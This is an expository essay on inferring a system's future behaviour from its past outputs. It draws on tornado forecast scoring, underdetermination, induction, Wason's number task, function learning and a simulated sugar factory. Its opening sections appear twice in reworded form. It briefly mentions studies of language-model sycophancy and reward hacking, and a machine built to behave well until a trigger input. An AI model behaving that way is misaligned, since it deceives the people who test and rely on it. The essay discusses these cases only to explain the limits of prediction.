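# Predicting a system's behaviour from its outputs alone

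## What it means to predict a system from its outputs

Predicting a system from its outputs means saying how it will respond to a new input, using only its responses to earlier ones. People do this constantly, without looking inside the system. A shopkeeper who has served the same customer for years can guess what she will buy on Friday, and a driver in a rented car knows after a few stops how sharply it brakes. Psychologists have measured how well people make such predictions, and philosophers have asked since the eighteenth century what justifies them.

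A *system* is anything that takes an input and returns an output, such as a pocket calculator, a lending office, a person answering questions, or a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer). The *observer* is whoever makes the prediction, usually a person and sometimes another program. The observer cannot look inside the system and has only the *record*, which is the inputs and outputs he or she has seen, and any beliefs he or she already holds about similar systems. The prediction is about a *new case*, which is an input or a set of conditions that is not in the record.

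New cases can closely resemble those in the record or differ greatly from them. Suppose an observer has watched a lending office decide two hundred applications in an ordinary year. If application 201 comes from the same town in the same month, little is new except the input. An application that arrives in the week after a banking crash falls under *shifted conditions*, meaning conditions different from those under which the office produced the record. The lender may now weigh factors that never mattered before, in which case the observer can't learn from the two hundred decisions how it weighs them.

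The observer partly chooses what counts as the input, and a poor choice can make a regular system look erratic. For example, when a vending machine runs out of crisps, a button that worked a minute ago returns nothing. The machine will seem random to an observer who records only the button presses, but orderly to one who also records the stock.

An observer who can choose the test inputs has a large advantage over one who only watches and will mostly see common inputs. Such an observer can look for an input on which two guesses about the system disagree, try it, and drop one of the guesses. This depends on having thought of the second guess, which people often fail to do, as the psychologist Peter Wason's number task illustrates. There are also inputs that no observer can arrange, such as a banking crash to test how a lender responds.

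### Three things to predict

An observer may try to predict a system's exact output, only whether it will succeed, or how often it will behave in a certain way across many conditions. For a language model, a program that produces text, predicting the exact output means saying which answer it will give to a particular question. Predicting success means saying whether that answer will be right, which an observer may be able to do without knowing what wrong answer the model would give. Predicting a rate means saying, for instance, in what share of a thousand conversations the model will agree with a mistaken user.

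Skill at one of these kinds of prediction may not carry over to another. An observer who can't predict the next toss of a fair coin can still predict that about half of a thousand tosses will come up heads. An observer may also predict a system well on the familiar questions in the record but misjudge how often it fails over a wider range. Research on language models often concerns rates. For example, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares ways of predicting how models behave on a set of measured traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

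### When is a score good?

An observer who gets 95 percent of predictions right may have learned a great deal about the system or nothing whatever. The standard example comes from weather forecasting. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental programme that forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, from March to May. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

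| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. Finley scored below this *baseline*, the score that a simple strategy would get without studying the system.

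Finley did know something about tornadoes. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that if he had scattered his hundred tornado forecasts at random, about two would have come true. He got 28. The always-"no" strategy wins on percentage correct because tornadoes are rare and the measure gives as much credit for an easy "no" as for a hard "yes". In 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure, which takes the share of actual tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) and subtracts the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752). The result is 0.523, where 1 would be perfect and the always-"no" strategy gets 0. Gilbert's own measure, which removes the hits expected by chance, gives 0.216. The same 2,803 forecasts therefore score 0.966, 0.523 or 0.216 depending on the measure,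 and a reader who sees only one of those scores should ask which simple strategy it has to beat.

A baseline is sometimes not enough to interpret a score. Suppose observers predict whether a neural network will win at a video game, and they are right 65 percent of the time where guessing would give 50. The network may be hard to predict, the game may be hard to read, or the observers may have been tired. To help separate these explanations, the experimenter can add a *comparison task*, in which the same observers make a second set of predictions, say about human players of the same game. If they also get 65 percent for the humans, the network is not especially hard to predict. If they get 85 percent, the difference probably has to do with the network, provided that the baselines match. If the human players win 85 percent of the time, an observer can score 85 percent by predicting a win every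 time.

The last thing to measure is *calibration*, the match between how confident an observer is and how often the observer is right. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the usual definition for forecasters: of the events to which a forecaster assigns a probability of 30 percent, 30 percent should occur in the long run. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Tornadoes occurred in 51 of Finley's 2,803 cases, or 1.8 percent, so a forecaster who announced a 1.8 percent chance every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the cases with tornadoes from those without. Dawid also proved that forecasters whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who update them by the rules of probability, will always expect to be well calibrated, so their calibration has to be checked against the outcomes.

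### Many systems fit the same record

All this concerns scoring predictions once the outcomes are in. Before that, the observer has to get from the record to the new case, and the record alone never fixes the answer. Suppose a system takes a whole number *n* and returns another number, and the record for *n* = 1, 2, 3 is

2, 4, 6.

Most people expect 8 next, because the outputs match the formula 2*n*. They match this formula equally well:

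2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3).

The formula 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) gives 2, 4 and 6 when *n* is 1, 2 and 3, because the product of the brackets is zero. When *n* is 4, the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the output is 8 + 6 = 14. Multiplying the product by a number *c* leaves the first three outputs unchanged but makes the fourth 8 + 6*c*, which can equal any number, depending on *c*.

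Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* when several different systems fit the same record but give different outputs in new cases. Each further test rules out some candidates but still leaves infinitely many. If the fourth output is 8, this rules out the formula that gives 14, but adding a fourth bracket to it, (*n* − 4), produces a formula that agrees with 2*n* up to the fourth output and then gives 34 for the fifth, where 2*n* gives 10.

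An observer who can't predict a system's next output may still be able to rule some outputs out. For example, an observer who somehow knew that a sequence of numbers always rises could exclude every number up to the latest one without knowing which number comes next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI systems, draws this distinction for decisions in new environments. Predictability is weak when the observer can guarantee that the system will not take at least one of the available decisions, and strong when the observer can exclude every decision but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

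The obvious reply to the 14 formula is that it is silly, and that in practice things go on as they have before. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked what supports that reply. The bread I ate yesterday nourished me, and I expect a similar loaf to nourish me tomorrow, but what reasoning leads from the first claim to the second? It cannot be a proof like those in geometry, because supposing that nature changes involves no contradiction. One can clearly imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow but tastes of salt. It cannot be an argument from experience either, because all such arguments assume that the future will resemble the past, and using one to support that assumption would be circular. The assumption's success so far does not help, since that is one more fact about the past. Hume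 said that he was quite satisfied on the point as an agent, and that he wanted to know the foundation of the inference only as a philosopher. The difficulty of justifying such inferences is called the problem of induction.

Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in which respects. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is green and also grue. The record therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two disagree about the first emerald to come out of the ground after *t*. Goodman later pointed out that this doesn't require any emerald to change colour. We can't dismiss "grue" just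 because its definition mentions a time, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and otherwise bleen, and would find our word contrived. Goodman answered that we trust "green" because people have long used it in making predictions. That describes the practice well, but it seems to me a weak guarantee for a system of a kind nobody has met before.

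## What it means to predict a system from its outputs

Predicting a system from its outputs means saying how it will respond to a new input after seeing only how it responded to earlier ones. People do this constantly. A shopkeeper can guess what a longtime customer will buy on Friday from her past purchases, and a driver in a rented car knows after a few stops how sharply it will brake. Psychologists have measured how well people make such predictions, and philosophers have asked since the eighteenth century what justifies them.

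A *system* is anything that takes an input and returns an output, such as a pocket calculator, a lending office, a person answering questions, or a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer). The *observer* is whoever makes the prediction, usually a person but sometimes another program. The observer cannot look inside the system and has only the *record*, meaning the inputs and outputs seen so far, and any existing beliefs about similar systems. The observer predicts what the system will do in a *new case*, meaning an input or a set of conditions that is not in the record.

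A new case may arise under conditions close to those of the recorded cases or far from them. Suppose an observer has watched a lending office decide two hundred applications in an ordinary year. Application 201, from the same town in the same month, is a new input under nearly the same conditions. An application that arrives in the week after a banking crash falls under *shifted conditions*, meaning conditions that differ from those under which the office made the recorded decisions. The lender may now weigh things that never mattered before, and the observer cannot learn how from the two hundred earlier decisions.

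The observer partly chooses what counts as the input, and a poor choice can make a regular system look erratic. A vending machine that has run out of crisps returns nothing for a button that worked a minute ago. An observer who records only the button presses will think the machine is random, and would have to record the stock as well to see that it is regular.

Prediction also depends on whether the observer can choose the test inputs. An observer who only watches will see mostly common inputs. One who can choose can look for an input on which two guesses about the system disagree, try it, and drop one of the guesses. This is a large advantage, but the observer has to think of the second guess first, which is the difficulty in the psychologist Peter Wason's number task. Some inputs also can't be produced on purpose, such as a banking crash to test how a lender responds.

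### Three things to predict

An observer may try to predict a system's exact output, whether it will succeed, or how often it will behave in a certain way across many conditions. For a language model, predicting the exact output means saying which answer it will give to a particular question. Predicting success means saying whether that answer will be right, and an observer may predict that it will be wrong without knowing what the wrong answer will be. Predicting a rate means saying, for instance, in what share of a thousand conversations the model will agree with a mistaken user.

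An observer who can predict how often a system does something may not be able to predict its individual outputs. For example, about half of a thousand tosses of a fair coin will come up heads, but nobody can predict the next toss. An observer may also predict single answers well on familiar questions and still misjudge the rate of failure over a wider range. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines predictions of this broader behaviour. It compares ways of predicting how language models score on a set of measured traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task).

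### When is a score good?

An observer who gets 95 percent of predictions right may have learned a great deal about the system or nothing whatever. A classic example comes from weather forecasting. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental programme that forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, from March to May. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

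| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. Finley's forecasts scored below this *baseline*, the score that a simple strategy would get without studying the system.

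Finley did know something about tornadoes. If he had made his hundred tornado forecasts at random, about two would have been expected to come true, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page on the example from an Australian weather research centre. In fact, 28 did. Always forecasting "no" still gets a higher percentage correct, because tornadoes are rare and an easy "no" counts as much as a hard "yes". In the same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that takes the share of actual tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) and subtracts the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752). Finley scores 0.523 on this measure, where a perfect forecaster would score 1 and always forecasting "no" scores 0. Gilbert's measure, which removes the hits expected by chance, gives him 0.216. The same forecasts therefore score 0.966, 0.523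 or 0.216 depending on the measure, and to interpret any one of these scores, a reader needs to know what a forecaster with no skill would get on the same measure.

A baseline is sometimes not enough to interpret a score. Suppose observers predict whether a neural network will win at a video game, and get 65 percent right where guessing would give 50. The network may be hard to predict, the game may be hard to read, or the observers may have been tired. A *comparison task* helps here. The same observers make a second set of predictions, say about human players of the same game, and the experimenter compares the two scores. If they also get 65 percent for the humans, the network is not especially hard to predict. If they get 85 percent, the difference probably has something to do with the network, provided that the baselines match. The baselines would not match if, for example, the human players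 won 85 percent of the time, because an observer could then score 85 percent by always predicting a win.

Observers may also be wrong about how good their predictions are. *Calibration* is the match between how confident an observer is and how often the observer is right. In an example from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 30 percent occur 30 percent of the time in the long run. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Someone who had announced a 1.8 percent chance of a tornado in every one of Finley's 2,803 cases would have been almost perfectly calibrated, since tornadoes occurred in 51 of them, but would not have identified which cases were dangerous. Dawid also proved that a coherent Bayesian, roughly a forecaster whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and change with the evidence as those rules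 require, expects to be well calibrated, so a forecaster's calibration has to be checked against the outcomes.

### Many systems fit the same record

Scoring comes after the fact. Beforehand, the observer has to get from the record to the new case, and the record alone never fixes the answer. Suppose a system takes a whole number *n* and returns another number, and the outputs for *n* = 1, 2, 3 are 2, 4, 6. Most people expect 8 next, because the outputs match the formula 2*n*. They match this formula equally well:

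2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

When *n* is 1, 2 or 3, the added product (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) is zero because one of its brackets is zero, so the output is 2, 4 or 6. When *n* is 4, the product is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and the output is 8 + 6 = 14. Multiplying the product by a number *c* changes the fourth output to 8 + 6*c*, so a suitable *c* can produce any fourth output.

*Underdetermination* means that several different systems fit the same record but give different outputs in new cases. A longer record excludes some candidates but still leaves infinitely many. For example, if the first three outputs are 2, 4 and 6, both 2*n* and 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3) fit. A fourth output of 8 excludes the second formula, which gives 14. But adding a fourth bracket, (*n* − 4), to the product makes a formula that matches 2*n* for the first four outputs and then gives 34 for the fifth,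 where 2*n* gives 10.

Ruling out some outputs can be useful even if several remain possible. An observer who somehow knew that the sequence always rises could rule out 5 as the next number without being able to name the right one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a theoretical paper on AI systems, defines weak predictability as being able to rule out with certainty at least one decision the system could take in a new environment, and strong predictability as being able to rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

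The obvious reason to reject the formula that gives 14 is that, in practice, things go on as they have before. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies this belief. Bread has nourished people in the past, and they expect a similar loaf to nourish them tomorrow. Hume wanted to know what reasoning leads from the first claim to the second. It cannot be a proof like those of geometry, because one can suppose without contradiction that nature changes. For example, one can clearly imagine something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every way except that it tastes of salt. It cannot be an argument from experience either, because all such arguments assume that the future will resemble the past, and using one to support that assumption is circular. Hume wrote that he was quite satisfied on the point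 as an agent, but as a philosopher he wanted to learn the foundation of the inference, and he could not find one.

Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if the future will resemble the past, we still need to know in which respects. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, yet the two disagree about the first emerald dug up after *t*. No emerald has to change colour for this. The mention of a time in its definition is not enough to dismiss "grue", because people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention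 a time to define "green". They would define it as grue for things examined before *t* and bleen for everything else, and would find "green" contrived. Goodman's own answer was that "green" has a long history of use in predictions and "grue" has none. That describes the practice well, but it gives little support for predictions about a kind of system that nobody has met before.

### What a prediction rests on

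Anyone who answers "8" has therefore assumed something about the system, perhaps that its rule is simple, or that a teacher chose the numbers so that a pupil could find the rule. That assumption is good for a school puzzle but false for a machine that someone built to behave well until the fourth input, even though the first three outputs would look the same in both cases.

A small example shows why prediction depends on the assumption. Take systems that accept four possible inputs and answer each with yes or no. There are 16 of them (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Once an observer has seen the answers to three inputs, two systems remain possible, one that answers yes to the fourth input and one that answers no. If all 16 were equally likely to begin with, the observer can't predict the fourth answer better than chance, even after three yeses in a row. The general result is the no-free-lunch theorem. *Aligning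 Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as saying that, without prior knowledge, all statistical learning systems generalise equally well when averaged over all possible sources of data.

People do much better than that in daily life, because the systems they meet are not an even sample of all possible systems. Ilievski and colleagues attribute the human talent for learning from a few examples to strong prior assumptions about how physical things behave and how other people act, which come from evolution and experience. These assumptions work well for everyday objects and people but may not work for a neural network, and researchers can test whether they do. Machine learning has a standard assumption that new data will resemble the training data, and Ilievski and colleagues note that there are no general guarantees when it doesn't.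 A prediction from a record is therefore as reliable as the assumption behind it. Even a long record, which helps a great deal when the assumption is true, can make an observer confidently wrong when it is false.

Researchers have tested such predictions in several settings. Experiments with a hidden number rule and a simulated factory test what people learn about a system when they choose the inputs themselves. Other studies test whether people can anticipate the labels a machine gives, using classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and fooling images (pictures designed to draw odd labels from a neural network). A spaceship game tests whether people are worse at predicting a neural network than at predicting another human. Studies of language models test whether one answer predicts the next well, and whether a model's own past behaviour is a better predictor than the behaviour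 of other models.

The remaining cases are arguments about what no observer, however skilled, could learn from outputs. The first is about how much a medical decision system's record can rule out once conditions change. The second is about whether any number of trials can reveal a rare failure in a sealed machine. The last uses a lookup table that stores a reply for every possible conversation to test whether outputs that match a person's can show what kind of system produced them. This question is close to Saul Kripke's doubt about which rule a person is following.

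## Guessing a hidden number rule and running a simulated factory

### The 2-4-6 task

In Peter Wason's number task, the observer can choose every input, but most people still get the rule wrong at first. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960) describes how Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about the relation between three numbers. They wrote down further sets of three, with a reason for each choice, and Wason told them after each set whether it fitted. Their earlier sets stayed in front of them on a sheet, so they didn't have to remember them. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If it was wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or ran past 45 minutes.

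The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six of the 29 students (21 percent) got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. Nine of the 22 then announced at least one more wrong rule. The most common first answer was that the numbers go up in twos.

One student, aged 19, tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. All three sets fitted, and she announced that the rule was adding two, since the numbers could hardly have any other connection. But her tests left the rule underdetermined. Wason's rule was that the numbers go up, so he would have answered yes to any set that goes up in twos. A single set that broke her rule but fitted his, such as 1, 17, 23, would have ruled out her guess. The set 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, because it breaks both rules and would get a "no" under either.

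The six students who were right first time tried 8 sets on average before announcing their rule, while the 22 who began with a wrong rule had tried 3.7. Wason also compared each reason that a student wrote down with the sets that the student tried next. The ratio of sets that conflicted with the reasons to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79 to 1 for the six and 0.24 to 1 for the other 22.

In 16 of 31 cases, the next set a student tried still fitted the rule that Wason had just told them was wrong. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Before giving up after 45 minutes, the student who had started with 1, 3, 5 proposed that the middle number is the average of the outer two, and then that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two. For numbers *a*, *b*, *c*, the first rule is *b* = (*a* + *c*)/2 and the second is *c* = *b* + (*b*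 − *a*), which is the same equation rearranged.

Wason considered whether the students assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6 because they were used to number-series problems on tests, where only one continuation counts as correct. That assumption would have been sensible on a test, but Wason had picked 2, 4, 6 because it suggests rules that are too narrow. He also pointed out that this can't excuse the nine students who announced two or more wrong rules, because after the first one they knew that several rules could fit.

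Wason scored the rules that students stated and did not ask them to predict his answers, but we can work out how well they would have done. Three different numbers drawn at random from a large range can come in six orders, and only one is increasing, so the right answer is "yes" one time in six. A student who believed that the numbers must go up in twos would say "no" to nearly every such set and be right about 83 percent of the time, which is no better than always saying "no".

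### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of a "confirmation bias". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, accepted the behaviour and disputed the label. People who have a guess about which cases have some property, they argued, tend to examine cases that should have it if the guess is right. They called this the positive test strategy. A negative test examines a case that should lack the property. Which kind of test can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the truth, as their examples for the guess "goes up by two" show:

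| True rule | Can a positive test expose the error? | Can a negative test expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the true rule |
| Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 breaks the true rule | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits the true rule |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 breaks the true rule | No |

The first row describes Wason's students' situation, where positive tests can't reveal a wrong guess. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who tried only sets that broke the guess would never have learned that it was wrong. Observers usually can't tell which row describes their own situation.

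They may still be able to judge which test is the better bet. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's guess about the risk factors picks out 50 people, of whom 30 have it. If the doctor examines someone whom the guess picks out, the chance of finding an error is 20 in 50, or 40 percent. If the doctor examines one of the other 950, the chance is 20 in 950, or about 2 percent. Klayman and Ha derived the general relation. When the guess picks out the same share *p* of cases as really have the property,

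chance that a positive test exposes an error = chance that a negative test does × (1 − *p*)/*p*

When *p* = 0.05, the multiplier is 19, which raises 2.1 percent to 40 percent. A positive test is more likely than a negative test to expose a wrong guess whenever fewer than half of the cases have the property. Klayman and Ha thought that most properties people investigate are rare in this sense, but they gave only a few examples, such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1 percent of people.

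The choice of test also depends on which error is worse. An employer may care more about hiring someone incompetent than about passing over a good applicant, and positive tests, which check people the guess says are competent, reveal bad hires. With a dangerous infectious disease, missed cases are worse, and only negative tests, which check people the guess says are uninfected, will find them.

Increasing sets are also a minority, one in six, so rarity can't explain what went wrong in Wason's task. The formula assumes that the guess is about as broad as the truth, but "goes up by two" covers a tiny fraction of the increasing sets. Klayman and Ha described a 1980 experiment by Tweney and colleagues that got round the problem by changing the labels. The experimenter called increasing sets DAX and all other sets MED. Participants did much better, even though they used fewer negative tests than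 usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on each. Testing their guesses about MED led them to sets they would otherwise have had little reason to try, so having a second guess helped them without requiring them to be more suspicious of the first.

### Straight lines beyond the record

A yes-or-no rule reveals little about what people expect where they have no data. To study that, psychologists use function learning, in which people learn from examples how one quantity depends on another. DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students learn how the amount of an unknown substance affects a person's level of arousal. In each of 200 rounds, a bar on a screen showed the amount on a scale from 0 to 100. The student set a second bar to the arousal they predicted, on a scale from 0 to 250, and a third bar then showed the correct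 value. The amounts shown were all between 30 and 70.

Each student learned one of three relations between the amount *x* and the arousal *y*. One was a straight line, *y* = 2.2*x* + 30. Another was an exponential curve that climbs and gradually levels off. The third was an arch that peaks at an amount of 50:

*y* = 210 − (*x* − 50)²/12

The students then predicted the arousal for 45 new amounts without seeing the answers. Fifteen of the amounts were between 30 and 70, fifteen were below 30, and fifteen were above 70.

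Inside the range, they were off by an average of 3.2 units on a scale of 250, nearly as good as the 2.4 they had reached by the end of training. Outside it, their predictions continued in roughly the right direction but were consistently too low for the straight line and too high for both curves.

The arch shows most clearly what the students were doing. Its true value is about 10 at amounts of 1 and 99. Of the 36 students who learned the arch, 29 extended it at both ends, and their average predictions there were 63 and 81. Repeating the value at the edge of the training range would have given 177, while continuing in a straight line at the arch's slope there would have given 80. On average, then, these students saw that arousal falls on both sides but largely missed that it falls increasingly fast, although a few followed the true curve closely.

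Of the other seven students, five extended the arch only at the low end, and two extended it at neither end and instead gave answers they had already learned. Inside the range, these seven were as accurate as everyone else, so nobody could have picked them out from those answers. McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues have since proposed, in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, that some people concentrate on remembering examples while others look for the rule behind them. They found both patterns of extrapolation.

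Seeing more different amounts within the range made no reliable difference to students' predictions outside it. Some saw 8 amounts many times over, and others saw 20 or 50. The cover story did not seem to matter much either. In a second experiment, 24 students learned an arch-shaped relation between a plant hormone and plant height. They were told only to learn the individual pairs, and they extrapolated in almost the same way.

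DeLosh and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which a person recalls the closest example and then moves away from it in a straight line:

prediction = output of the closest example + local slope × distance from that example

They set the model's parameters using only the last 50 training rounds and then compared its predictions with the students' responses to the new amounts. The model fitted their responses better than two models in which people learn a formula and one in which they only associate inputs with outputs. It did less well on the straight line. With one set of parameters for all three relations, the model continued the line exactly, whereas the students' responses fell below it.

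In *A rational model of function learning*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) proposed a Bayesian explanation for the preference for straight lines. An observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible relation (the prior) and multiplies it by how probable that relation makes the data. Their fullest model divides relations into rising lines, falling lines, quadratic curves such as the arch, and other smooth curves, with prior weights in the proportion 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, or about 88, 11, 1.1 and 0.1 percent. The data would have to be 80 times more probable under a quadratic than under a rising line for the observer to find the two equally believable. The prior matters most beyond the range of the examples, where the data do least to narrow down the possible relations.

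The model also bears on an old dispute about whether people learn a rule or judge by similarity to past cases. Suppose an observer considers only straight lines, *y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*, and has beliefs about *b*₀ and *b*₁ that are independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The outputs this observer expects at two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) of 1 + *x*₁*x*₂. A second observer who assumes only this covariance, without thinking of a line, will make exactly the same predictions. Lucas and colleagues used the general form of this equivalence to combine rules and similarity in one model. A person's predictions may therefore not reveal which of the two they are using.

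The best evidence that people favour rising lines before they see any data comes from a 2007 experiment by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, which Lucas and colleagues reviewed. Each person in a chain learned from the previous person's answers. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shape or random points. The later answers tended towards the same rising line, with a slope of one through zero, whatever the starting pattern. Each person's answers combine the examples they saw with their own expectations, so in a long enough chain the original examples stop affecting the answers.

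Lucas and colleagues chose their four kinds of relation in light of such results, so the weights describe people's bias towards straight lines more than they explain it. The weights also don't follow from which relations people find hard to learn. Across 13 relations from earlier experiments, the full model's errors had a correlation of 0.89 with people's errors, while the errors of a version restricted to quadratic functions had a correlation of 0.93. What people already know about the subject also influences their predictions. In Byun's doctoral dissertation, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, people tended to fall back on what they already believed when they extrapolated, even after learning the relation very well.

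### The sugar factory

In these experiments a given amount of the substance always produced the same arousal. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people running simulated systems, including a sugar factory in which the same number of workers can produce very different amounts of sugar. The person in charge sets the number of workers in each round and tries to reach a target output. The factory follows the rule

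output = 2 × workers − previous output

with workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. Both run from 1 to 12, and a result beyond either limit becomes 1 or 12. In about two-thirds of rounds the program also moves the output up or down by one at random.

Suppose the last output was 6 and the manager employs 8 (800 workers). Ignoring the random part, the next output is 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. If the manager is pleased and changes nothing, the next is 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, and the one after that is 10 again. The drop from 10 to 6 looks like bad luck or a fault to someone who expects a steady workforce to give steady production.

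The usual target is 9, and outputs of 8, 9 and 10 all count as hits. By the rule, the right number of workers is halfway between the last output and 9. After an output of 6, that is 7.5, so either 7 or 8 workers will do, giving outputs of 8 or 10. Once the output is 9, a workforce of 9 would keep it there without random changes. But if chance raises the output to 10, the same workforce produces 8 in the next round, and another random change can lower that to 7, so the manager has to keep adjusting the workforce.

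Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but had no effect on how well they answered written questions about them. Verbal instruction did improve their answers. People who controlled the system better tended to answer the questions worse. Broadbent and his colleagues came to distinguish two ways of learning. One is selective and effortful, and people can report what they have learned. The other is a passive build-up of information about what goes with what, which people may be able to use even if they can't put it into words.

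Berry herself co-wrote one of the main challenges to this reading of the correlation. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, described the factory as a table of 144 combinations, pairing 12 possible previous outputs with 12 possible workforces. Good managers stay close to the target and so meet few of these combinations, while bad managers meet more. The questions, however, were drawn from across the table. One gave the current output as 6,000 tons and the next workforce as 900, and asked for the resulting output. The rule gives 12,000 tons, which is well away from the target, so a good manager may never have tried a similar combination.

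Buchner and colleagues had 38 students in Bonn run a simulated factory for two blocks of 30 rounds. The students hit the target in about 8 rounds of the first block and 9 of the second. In each block they met only about 20 different combinations on average, a seventh of those possible. They then answered 12 questions and got 5 right. Each question had 12 possible answers, and the experimenters also accepted the values next to the correct one, so guessing would have given at most 3 correct answers. Students who hit the target more often had seen fewer combinations, and students who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly. A negative correlation between hitting the target and answering correctly can therefore arise without two competing kinds of learning.

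Buchner and colleagues expected this only at an intermediate stage, because people who have learned nothing will do badly on both measures and those who have worked out the formula will do well on both. Their argument also applies more directly to the correlation than to the finding that practice improved only control. Practice near the target probably teaches people little about the rest of the table, but there are other possible explanations. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) raised further problems with establishing whether knowledge of the factory is explicit.

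People's goals also affect what they learn. In a doctoral thesis, Geddes (1997) used another of Berry and Broadbent's tasks, in which participants interact with a simulated person. Participants who had to search for a pattern learned an explicit rule, while those who had to control the person's behaviour learned particular instances. A manager who keeps choosing whatever worked last time, like Wason's students who kept trying sets that went up in twos, collects many results from a small part of the possible inputs. So running a system well may be poor preparation for predicting how it responds to other inputs. The spaceship game tests a separate question, whether skill at a task helps people predict another player's results.

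### Where these assumptions work

The assumption that a guess is about as broad as the true rule works well when the property is rare and people have a fair idea how rare. It fails when the first examples all come from a small part of what the rule allows, as 2, 4, 6 did. A low error rate in that part is then no evidence about the rest.

Extending a straight line works for almost any smooth system over a short enough distance. For the arch, a straight line drawn from the edge of the training range is off by *d*²/12, where *d* is the distance beyond the edge. The error is less than a tenth of a unit at one unit out, about 8 at ten units, and 70 at 29 units, where the test ended. The students could not tell from their examples how far they could safely extend the line, because the curve might have straightened out beyond an input of 70. If a system jumps at some threshold, a straight line can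 fail at the next input.

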